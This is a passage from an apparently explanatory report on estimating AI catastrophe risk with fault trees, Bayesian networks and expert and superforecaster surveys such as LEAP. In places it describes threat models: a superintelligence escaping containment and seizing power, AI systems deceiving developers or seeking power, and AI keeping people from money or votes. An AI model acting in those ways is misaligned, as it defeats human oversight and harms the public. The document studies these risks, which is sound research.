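The same mistake at an AND gate makes the risk look too small. If humanity could survive either attack alone but not both, the correct probability of extinction would be 10% × 40% × 50% = 2%. Multiplying the route totals gives 4% × 5% = 0.2%, a tenth of the correct figure. The same mistake can make safeguards that share a weakness look far too reliable.

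The tree also helps set priorities. Preventing the theft would remove the whole 7%, while blocking the pathogen would leave the 4% from cyberattacks.

An event tree for the same example starts with the theft, then branches on whether the cyberattack succeeds and again on whether the pathogen does. The five end states are no theft (90%), both attacks succeeding (2%), only the cyberattack succeeding (2%), only the pathogen succeeding (3%) and neither succeeding (3%). They form a partition, and the three deadly ones add up to 7%. Later branches can depend on earlier ones. If a cyberattack that shut down hospitals raised the pathogen's chance of success from 50% to 80%, the probability of both succeeding would rise from 2% to 3.2%, but the total for the three deadly end states would stay at 7%.

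### Why a Bayesian network is coherent

In the fault tree, neither attack could happen without the theft. A Bayesian network can relax this assumption by giving each attack one probability if the theft happens and another if it doesn't. Suppose that without the theft, attackers using other AI models have a 1% chance of succeeding with a cyberattack and a 2% chance with a pathogen. Multiplying the probabilities along the arrows then fills in the whole table.

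| Attacks that succeed | Model stolen | Model not stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2% | 0.02% |
| Cyberattack only | 2% | 0.88% |
| Pathogen only | 3% | 1.78% |
| Neither | 3% | 87.32% |
| Total | 10% | 90% |

The probability of at least one successful attack is now 9.7%. Experts had to supply five numbers (one for the theft and two for each attack) instead of the seven that a table of eight cells normally requires. Five are enough because the theft is assumed to be the only link between the two attacks.

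A network also lets analysts update probabilities on new evidence. If a cyberattack kills over 10% of people, the probability that someone stole the model rises from 10% to 4 / 4.9 = 82%. The probability of a successful pathogen attack therefore rises from 6.8% to about 41%, even though neither attack causes the other.

A fully specified network is coherent by construction. Its cells can't be negative and add up to 100%, and every probability an analyst calculates from it is a sum of cells or a ratio of such sums. But someone who supplied these five numbers might answer 3% when asked directly about the catastrophe. The network reveals the conflict but doesn't show whether the 3% or the five numbers are wrong.

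A network can also be badly incomplete even when its probabilities are coherent. If it leaves out a route to catastrophe, its estimate of the total risk is too low. If it leaves out a second shared cause, such as governments that respond badly to any emergency, it understates the correlation between the attacks.

A further problem is size. A yes-or-no variable with *n* yes-or-no causes needs 2ⁿ conditional probabilities, so three causes require 8 and ten require 1,024. A common shortcut is the noisy-OR formula, which assumes that each cause that is present has its own separate chance of producing the outcome:

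P(outcome) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that each cause that is present would produce the outcome by itself. The "leak" p₀ stands for causes outside the model. With a leak of 1% and two causes at 20% and 30%, the result is 1 − 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 44.6%. For ten causes, the formula needs only 11 numbers. It is a poor choice for causes that depend on each other, such as a stolen model that is useless without a skilled team to run it.

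For some variables, data can gradually replace opinion. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small set of cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. An expert who gives phishing attacks a 10% success rate, with a weight of 20 cases, is treated as having seen 2 successes in 20 attacks. If 5 of the next 30 real attacks succeed, the estimate becomes 7 out of 50, or 14%. The method is much less useful for mass death, because there are no cases to add.

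### A fault tree for superintelligence

One of the first applications to AI catastrophe came from Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. They considered an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans, gains enough power to take over the world, and then causes a global catastrophe. An AND gate near the top of their fault tree joins six conditions:

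- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- Humans build an AI that can start the process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in their tree, because they thought estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They also assumed, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself. A total probability from their tree would therefore leave out some futures that count as disempowerment in ESPAI.

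In places, Barrett and Baum didn't know how the causes combine. For example, developers might make an AI's goals safe before it starts improving itself, or correct them during the process. If either measure is enough, safety fails only when both fail, which is an AND gate. If both are necessary, safety fails when either fails, which is an OR gate. Barrett and Baum labeled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is 25% with AND and 75% with OR. Someone who gives AND a 60% chance would then put the overall chance of failure at 60% × 25% + 40% × 75% = 45%.

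Even careful authors can confuse AND and OR gates. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* escaping. With the same 50% figures, and assuming the two failures are independent, the chance that containment fails is 75% with "or" and 25% with "and".

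They tried to cover unknown routes with catch-all "other" branches. This is better than omitting those routes, but someone would have to assign probabilities to the branches, and the experiments with car failures suggest that these probabilities would be too low.

### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

The most developed attempt to fill in such a model concerns cybercrime. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), researchers at SaferAI place small fault and event trees inside a Bayesian network. They estimate the yearly damage from one type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. For example, if 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage, the yearly damage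 is $50 million. If AI raises the attempts to 15 per group and the success rate to 8%, the damage rises to $120 million.

The researchers first estimate these factors without AI. They then ask experts how each would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The experts follow the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate:

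1. Each expert investigates the question and makes a first estimate alone.
2. The experts discuss their estimates and reasons.
3. Each expert makes a second estimate alone.
4. The researchers aggregate the second estimates.

An estimate consists of four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. Researchers use this format to reduce overconfidence. A computer then draws thousands of possible values from these ranges, in sets that each come from a single expert, and runs each set through the network. This avoids a problem with Bates's method, which could combine different people's answers into forecasts that nobody held.

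*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Human experts followed the protocol for only one type, ransomware against small companies. The researchers invited 43 people and nine accepted. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability, then revise them after a discussion led by superforecasters. This takes weeks or months, so for the other eight types the team used five simulated experts, all of them the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different professional profiles.

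In seven of the nine models, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage. Expected damage fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI would sometimes mislead attackers or slow them down. The experts also gave narrower ranges than in the estimates without AI, which lowered the average by excluding some of the most expensive outcomes. Part of the fall therefore probably has nothing to do with AI's effect on crime.

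The inputs weren't always consistent either. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI model, although the researchers had told them that it could do everything the weaker one could. One human expert gave the same estimate at every level of capability, and another gave an estimate with AI that was a third of their estimate without it. A Bayesian network allows such inputs because each row of a probability table only has to be valid on its own.

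For the one attack that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies these factors, so the gaps compound, and the increase in total damage calculated from the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times that calculated from the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the models more useful for comparing risks and showing where experts disagree.

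The models also have gaps that would matter more for mass death than for cybercrime. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, which leaves out unlisted routes. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, so they probably miss rare disasters, which the researchers recommend modeling separately. The network is also only partly specified, so an analyst can calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not the chance that one step succeeds given the success of any other.

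### Deep uncertainty and false precision

One objection to all these models is that the uncertainty about AI is too deep for them. A reactor has known parts, and engineers can list in advance most of the ways they fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) points out that developers have no comparable blueprint for an AI model, because its inner workings come from training rather than design. Experts therefore disagree about which events belong in the tree as well as how likely they are.

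Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where this disagreement was clear. The 22 experts had no agreed way to choose between fault trees, Bayesian networks and other structures, or to decide when a list of scenarios is complete enough. Because lists leave scenarios out, many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can be enough to show that a danger deserves attention, but not that an AI system is safe.

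Adding detail to a model may not help, and the report warns that it can create a "false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. A model with five factors has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten factors has 45. Most current models assume the factors are independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so they are poorly suited to modeling attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Modelers can add a copy of each variable for each time period, but then they have to estimate many more numbers.

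A fault tree can produce a precise-looking result from very uncertain inputs. In the stolen-model example, it gives 2% if the theft is put at 5% and the two attacks at 20% and 25%, but 18% if the theft is put at 20% and the attacks at 60% and 75%. Few experts could confidently rule out either set of figures, so reporting "7%" alone would be misleading.

Modelers respond by reporting ranges, testing how much each assumption matters, and building several models with different structures. Jackson and colleagues argue that models can give different estimates of the risk but the same answer about which measure would reduce it most. In the example, preventing the theft reduces the risk more than blocking the pathogen does at both 2% and 18%. Barrett and Baum add that uncertainty is a reason to estimate the numbers carefully rather than leave them out. Without the numbers, anyone who decides how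 much to spend on preventing theft still has to guess how important it is.

This is a good defense of using the models to compare precautions, though agreement between them is weaker evidence when they all omit the same possibility. For example, if attackers can download an equally capable model, preventing the theft achieves little, yet every version of the fault tree above would still rank it first among precautions.

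The defense is less convincing for the total probability of catastrophe. Flood models can be compared with records of past floods, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way. The workshop report suggests testing parts of a model instead, for example by running trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers. Such trials could correct the estimate for one step in an attack, but they couldn't reveal a route the modelers never thought of. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation and three other industries use probabilities but also require firm guarantees against the worst failures. AI developers can't yet provide such guarantees.

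## Forecasts conditional on scenarios and early indicators

A full model of AI catastrophe needs a probability for every step and branch. A survey can ask for much less, such as the probability of catastrophe given one condition. Some questions ask how likely a catastrophe would be under a particular scenario for AI progress, for example if AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030. Others ask how much an observable early sign, such as an AI system deceiving its developers, would change the forecast.

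In both cases, a coherent forecaster's overall figure is a weighted average of the risk if the supposition is true and the risk if it is false, so it can't be higher than both or lower than both.

### Learning that something happened and making it happen

A conditional probability describes what to believe after learning that something happened, which can differ from the effect of making it happen. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked eight superforecasters about a future in which aligned AGI, meaning highly capable AI that also does well on safety tests, does not exist by 2070. On average, this condition lowered their probability of extinction through AI by 2100 to 0.8 times its original value. The researchers suggest that the forecasters thought a world without aligned AGI was more likely to have no AGI at all than to have only unaligned AGI.

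Some invented figures show how this works.

| Situation in 2070 | Probability | Risk of extinction through AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 40% | 0.1% |
| Aligned AGI | 45% | 1% |
| Only unaligned AGI | 15% | 2% |

The overall risk is 0.79%. Someone who learns that there is no aligned AGI can rule out the middle row, which lowers the estimate by about a fifth, to (0.04% + 0.30%) / 55% = 0.62%. But suppose a government prevents aligned AGI by banning research on alignment but not on AGI, so that every AGI in the middle row is unaligned instead. The risk then rises by more than half, to 40% × 0.1% + 60% × 2% = 1.24%.

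The same difference appears in a forecast from LEAP, the expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Panelists estimated how much money Americans would report losing to cybercrime in 2026. The median expert answered $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. AI capabilities in 2030 can't affect losses in 2026, so some of the gap must come from what rapid progress by 2030 would imply about AI in 2026.

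### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The cybercrime question belonged to LEAP's ninth wave, the same May and June 2026 survey that asked about AI-driven events killing at least 50 people. Panelists also forecast an AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians:

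| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The medians rise with the deadline, as they should. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill 10% of people, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

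The Forecasting Research Institute correctly describes the gap between the two forecasts as a fivefold increase in risk, but it doesn't follow that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. If governments held AI back until 2030 and then lifted the restrictions, progress by 2030 would count as slow, but the risk by 2100 might be close to the rapid scenario's 10%. Slow progress would be more reassuring if it happened because advanced AI had turned out to be very hard to build. The experts' 2% presumably covers both cases, and it is impossible to tell how much weight they gave each one.

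### How much of the risk comes from AI

Panelists also forecast a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave 15% by 2100. The 10% for an AI-related catastrophe is lower, as it should be, because catastrophes from any cause include AI-related ones. Some experts could still have given a higher probability to an AI-related catastrophe than to one from any cause, but checking this would require each expert's answers to both questions.

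The institute used those pairs to calculate what share of the total risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. For rapid progress, dividing the median AI risk by the median total risk also gives 10 / 15 = 67%, but the two methods can give different results, as an example with three imaginary experts shows.

| Expert | AI-related catastrophe | Any catastrophe | AI's share |
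|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 11% | 91% |
| C | 14% | 15% | 93% |
| Median | 10% | 15% | 91% |

The medians for the two outcomes are the same as LEAP's, but they come from different experts. The median share is 91%, which better measures how much of the risk a typical expert attributes to AI, because each share comes from one person.

The experts disagreed about what would count as a catastrophe without AI. Those who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming part of every way a catastrophe could happen, so hardly any would be free of AI. Others thought the main dangers unrelated to AI were substantial. The institute's wording allows both views because it calls the outcome "AI-related" in some places and "directly caused by AI" in another.

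Suppose an expert assigns 4% to catastrophes that AI causes directly, 6% to wars and pandemics in which it plays some part, and 5% to everything else. AI's share of the total is then 27% if only the direct catastrophes count, and 67% if the wars and pandemics count too.

The broad reading would also exaggerate the difference between the scenarios. Under rapid progress, AI would be involved in almost everything, so more wars and pandemics would count as AI-related even if they were no more likely. Forecasts of catastrophe from any cause avoid this problem. Dividing the 2% under slow progress by the median share of 30% gives a total risk of about 7%, compared with 15% under rapid progress. The total risk would then roughly double, while the AI-related risk would rise fivefold. This estimate is rough, for the reason the three experts illustrate.

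### Recovering an overall probability

Someone who wants LEAP's overall risk by 2100 could try to calculate it from the scenarios. There is also a moderate scenario between the other two, so

overall risk = P(slow) × 2% + P(moderate) × m + P(rapid) × 10%,

where m is the risk under moderate progress. For the weights, an obvious source is LEAP's first wave, from the summer of 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported average answers of 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. With these weights, the overall risk is 2.9% + 49% × m.

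The institute's summary of the ninth wave has no figure for m. If moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress and at most as dangerous as rapid progress, m is between 2% and 10%, and the overall risk is between 3.8% and 7.8%.

Even this range depends on treating the three scenarios as a partition. In the first wave, they were descriptions, and panelists had to consider which one best matched reality. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, no human freelancer could outperform AI, and robots could fix the plumbing in any home in the world. If software advanced quickly while robots barely improved, some people would call that rapid progress and others would call it moderate.

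Every future best matches one of the three scenarios, so each person could sort all futures into three groups. But someone asked to suppose rapid progress will probably picture the scenario as described and may forget the much faster futures in the same group, which could be the most dangerous of all.

The weights are also older than the risk estimates, and experts' expectations of AI's impact had risen in the meantime. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 that the same people made about nine months apart. On its scale, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, so they might now give rapid progress a probability above 23%.

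Another difficulty is that the weights are means and the risks are medians, and neither shows whether the experts who think a scenario more likely also think it more dangerous. Suppose half the experts give rapid progress a 10% chance and a 2% risk of catastrophe if it happens, and the other half give it a 40% chance and an 18% risk. Multiplying the averages gives 25% × 10% = 2.5%. Multiplying each expert's own figures and then averaging gives 3.7%, because the experts who think rapid progress more likely also give it the higher risk.

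LEAP's experts also gave a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, apparently without assuming a scenario, which allows a rough check. With the 2025 weights, the slow and rapid scenarios alone contribute 0.25 percentage points. For the total to be 0.3%, the risk under moderate progress would have to be about 0.1%, barely more than the 0.08% under slow progress. That is possible, but a smaller weight on rapid progress would fit the total at least as well.

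### Predicted votes reported as probabilities

The 28% and 23% have a more basic problem. They are forecasts of the percentage of LEAP panelists who would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress, not probabilities of the scenarios themselves. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless wrote in November 2025 that "the average expert thinks there is a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario being the closest match.

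Four days after the report came out, Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress and that, without a lower option, respondents might forecast too much. This objection now looks weaker for software than for household tasks. By May 2026, the evaluation group METR had found that Anthropic's Mythos model could do software tasks that take people about three hours with 80% success. A model like that might well manage half of all eight-hour software jobs, but METR's result doesn't cover physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

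A few days later, Bouchard added the more damaging criticism that a predicted vote share isn't a probability. A prediction that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, someone who expects 23% of panelists to vote for "rapid" would answer 23% whether they were almost certain of that share or very unsure.

The blogger titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, using a hypothetical panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The panelist thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of getting the most votes if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. They also expect 49 of 57 panelists to vote for "rapid" in the first case and 13 in the second.

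| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | – | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to get the most votes? | 23% × 90% + 77% × 20% | 36% |
| What share of the panel will vote for "rapid"? | (23% × 49 + 77% × 13) / 57 | 37% |

The survey asked the third question, a footnote described the second, and the main text reported the responses as if they were answers to the first. The best answer to the third question also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP uses squared error, so the best answer is an average of the two possible votes. Under absolute error, it would be the more likely result, 13 votes.

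Probably few panelists did any of this. The question was over three pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, while others predicted the vote.

Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied to Bouchard that asking about the panel's votes let the researchers reward accurate answers. Without the panel's verdict, people could argue in 2030 about which scenario had come true. Murphy also pointed out that the phrase "best matching" extends the slow and rapid scenarios to cover slower and faster futures, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Ezra Karger, a co-author, told titotal that asking about the group helps with stubborn respondents, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict what their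 colleagues will say. Karger added that the issue had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate them.

By December 2, 2025, the researchers had corrected both the report and their announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. They now write that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but it doesn't fix the answers of people who misunderstood the question. titotal suggested asking for the probability of each scenario directly, then adding questions about the vote that the researchers can score. Both would be worth having, since the direct questions show what people believe and the scored ones give them a reason to think carefully.

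Even if everyone had understood the question, a predicted vote of 23% would be compatible with very different beliefs about AI.

| Vote for "rapid" if it happens | Vote for "rapid" if it doesn't | Chance of rapid progress implied by a 23% vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 5% | 24% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 86% | 23% | 0% |

The last row uses titotal's figures for the vote. A panelist who expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" even without rapid progress could predict 23% overall only if they gave rapid progress a probability of zero.

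The error matters less for the overall risk, though, than the missing figure for moderate progress. Moving ten percentage points of weight from moderate to rapid progress adds at most 0.8 points to the total, while the possible values of m span almost four points.

A similar question in LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, was better posed. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, over half of them will agree that AGI exists. This is a single event, so the answer is a probability, though it still mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. The median expert gave 80%, and a median date of 2050 if it happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 80% × 50% = 40%, not the 50% that the median date might suggest. If the chance grows steadily between the published dates, it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

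### Disagreement about progress and about its consequences

Conditional forecasts can also show why forecasters disagree. In a survey released in March 2026, economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public predicted AI's effects on the economy, including its effects if AI progresses rapidly. Two people who predict different rates of economic growth may expect different AI capabilities or different effects from the same capabilities, and only their conditional forecasts can show which.

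The same approach works for catastrophe. Suppose Ana and Ben give these figures:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk otherwise | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 2% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Ben | 40% | 20% | 2% | 9.2% |

Ana's estimate of the overall risk would rise to only 1.4% if she accepted Ben's view of AI progress but kept her own view of the danger, and to 5.6% if she did the reverse. They could therefore agree on how fast AI will improve and still disagree widely about the overall risk.

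On their own, the two changes add 0.2 and 4.4 points, but the whole gap is 8 points. The other 3.4 points appear only when Ana makes both changes, because a higher chance of rapid progress matters more to someone who considers it dangerous. There is no single correct way to divide these points between the two disagreements.

When many experts make forecasts, researchers can divide the variance, a measure of how spread out the predictions are, into uncertainty within each expert's forecast and disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the variance was within experts and 51% between them, across the questions where experts could express uncertainty. For example, if one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours, another expects 20%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, half the variance is within experts and half is between them.

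That kind of split would be misleading for a rare yes-or-no outcome. If one expert gives catastrophe 1% and another gives it 9%, disagreement accounts for only 3% of the variance, even though the second probability is nine times the first. Nearly all the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty about the outcome. For catastrophes, comparing the forecasts directly, as with Ana and Ben, is more informative.

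### Which early signs are worth watching

Ben might change Ana's mind faster by pointing to an early sign that they will both be able to see. McCaslin and colleagues looked for such signs by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for an hour each. Each person gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their estimate a lot. The interviewers built these events into a "conditional tree", a simple Bayesian network that starts with an early sign and ends with extinction or survival. The team turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best.

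To rank the questions, they used the value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. Write X for extinction through AI and E for the early sign. The value of information is

P(E) × D(P(X given E), P(X)) + P(not E) × D(P(X given not E), P(X)),

where D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far a new probability q is from the old probability p. A sign scores well if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecast substantially. Since someone who starts near zero has little uncertainty to remove, the team divided each score by the most that person could learn, which is what they would gain from finding out whether X happens.

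One superforecaster's answers make a good example. The sign was that, by 2030, AI systems keep large numbers of people from their money, from voting or from moving freely. This person gave it a 0.5% chance, and would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The probability if it doesn't happen then follows from the law of total probability:

(0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5% ≈ 0.05%.

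The two conditional forecasts, weighted by probability, average to the original, as they must: 0.5% × 10% + 99.5% × 0.05% ≈ 0.1%. The value of information is 0.00198, or 25% of the maximum possible value of 0.00791. An event with a 50% chance of happening that would move this person's risk to either 0.12% or 0.08% scores only about 0.25% of the maximum.

These are some average scores from the superforecasters and from 11 concerned experts, each of whom answered only some of the questions. The last two rows are popular questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

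| Early sign | By | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from their money, votes or free movement | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
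| An AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Machines reach parity with human intelligence | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The superforecasters mostly looked for concrete harm, while the experts put more weight on whether alignment succeeds. The superforecasters started with an average probability of extinction of 0.25%, and the experts started with 16.8%.

For signs due by 2030, the superforecasters found the interview questions nine times as informative, on average, as popular questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets (p = 0.025). For later dates, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.10).

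The ninefold advantage probably overstates how good the interviews were. The same eight superforecasters had already given quick judgments on all 75 questions, and the team used those judgments to help choose which questions to test properly. The platform questions were included because they were popular, and they weren't written to predict extinction.

The averages also depend heavily on individuals. The superforecaster in the example raised the score for the sign about money and voting far above what the other seven gave it. On average, the eight gave this sign a 16% probability and estimated that it would multiply the risk of extinction by 13.4. One person couldn't consistently hold both views, because an event with a 16% chance can multiply a risk by at most 1 / 0.16 = 6.25. Otherwise, the risk if the event happens, weighted by the event's chance, would exceed the overall risk. The survey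 checked each person's answers for this contradiction and asked for corrections, but the averages can still exceed the limit.

Seven of the superforecasters later considered four of the signs together. They estimated the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of signs appearing or not, and the risk of extinction under each. The 16 combinations form a partition, so the researchers could show the forecasters the overall risk their answers implied. The group's estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times its starting figure if all four signs appeared, and 0.3 times that figure if none did.

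The starting figure was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the main survey. Two people had raised their forecasts substantially in the meantime, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. They could have changed their minds because of recent events or because they had pictured 16 futures in detail, as with the unpacking effect. The researchers also averaged the probabilities and the risks separately before multiplying them, which can shift the total.

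Forecasters who don't have months for interviews can use the paired conditional questions on Metaculus, in which they estimate the probability of an outcome if a condition is met and if it isn't. Together with an overall forecast of the outcome, these two estimates imply a probability for the condition. If a forecaster gives catastrophe a 4% chance with the condition, a 1% chance without it and a 2% chance overall, the condition must have a probability of (2 − 1) / (4 − 1) ≈ 33%, so also giving it 60% would be inconsistent.

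Metaculus can score only one question in each pair, because the other depends on a condition that wasn't met. LEAP has the same problem, since at most one of its scenarios will come true. But researchers can test whether people change their minds as they said they would before the final outcome is known. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this when their first questions resolve in 2030.

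## Checking answers for contradictions and correcting them

Researchers will have to wait until 2030 for that test, but they can look for contradictions as soon as a forecaster has answered. To do so, they need to ask for at least one number that the forecaster's other answers determine or limit. Each row below shows a different imaginary forecaster who fails one such check. All the outcomes are by 2100.

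| Check | Answers | What coherence requires | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | Extinction through AI 6%, no extinction through AI 91% | A total of 100% | 3 points |
| Partition | AI kills everyone 6%, over 10% but not everyone 9%, 10% or fewer 90% | A total of 100% | 5 points |
| Nested outcomes | AI kills everyone 6%, AI kills over 10% of people 4% | At least 6% for the second | 2 points |
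| Conditional against joint | Loss of control 20%, extinction given loss of control 40%, both 5% | 20% × 40% = 8% for both | 3 points |
| Weighted average | Rapid progress 30%, extinction 10% if rapid and 2% if not, 6% overall | 30% × 10% + 70% × 2% = 4.4% overall | 1.6 points |
| Rewording | "AI kills everyone" 6%, "no human survives AI" 3% | The same answer twice | 3 points |

Gaps in different checks are hard to compare or add up. Yuan and colleagues square the gap for complements and partitions, but for a nested chain they average the amounts by which each outcome's probability exceeds that of the next wider one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, 2024) use a single unit for ten kinds of check. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as a market maker's prices and measure a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by moving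 those prices. If someone gives an event 50% and its complement 60%, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01, which they count as a failure. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but the profit is 0.057 because the measure weights gaps near 0% and 100% more heavily. The cutoff for failure leaves room for noise, such as a forecaster who says 48% one day and 50% the next.

### Why some coherent set always scores better

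The simplest correction is projection, which replaces the answers with the nearest coherent set. For the forecaster who gives 6% to AI killing everyone and 4% to AI killing over 10% of people, the nearest coherent pair is 5% and 5%. The corrected pair has a lower total squared error whether AI kills everyone, over 10% of people but not everyone, or 10% or fewer.

| What happens | Error of 6% and 4% | Error of 5% and 5% | Reduction |
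|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills 10% of people or fewer | 0.06² + 0.04² = 0.0052 | 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.0050 | 0.0002 |
| AI kills over 10%, some survive | 0.06² + 0.96² = 0.9252 | 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.9050 | 0.0202 |
| AI kills everyone | 0.94² + 0.96² = 1.8052 | 0.95² + 0.95² = 1.8050 | 0.0002 |

De Finetti discovered this connection between coherence and squared error. Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) that it holds for every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if people expect their best score when they report what they believe. For any incoherent set of answers, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. No other set of answers can beat a coherent one in every outcome.

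The reason is clear on a graph with the probability of extinction on the horizontal axis and the probability of the wider catastrophe on the vertical axis. The three possible outcomes are the points (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the coherent pairs fill the triangle between them. A forecast's squared error is its squared distance from the point for the outcome that occurs. The pair (0.06, 0.04) lies just outside the triangle, and moving it to the nearest point on the triangle brings it closer to all three corners, so its squared error falls whichever outcome occurs.

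*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines incoherence as the distance to the nearest coherent set, and shows that moving to that set improves the score by at least that distance if the distance measure matches the scoring rule. In the example, each figure moves by one percentage point, so the squared distance is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002, which is exactly the reduction in the first and third rows.

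For conditional forecasts, the penalty applies only if the condition is met. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* reports that the link between coherence and good scores still holds with this change for bounded scoring rules. Projection is harder for conditional forecasts, because the product rule multiplies unknown probabilities, and the nearest coherent set may not be unique.

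### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers only the total error over the linked questions, so projection can make a single answer worse. If AI kills 10% of people or fewer, projection lowers the error on the extinction question from 0.0036 to 0.0025 but raises the error on the wider question from 0.0016 to 0.0025. Someone scored only on the wider question would have done better by keeping the original 4%.

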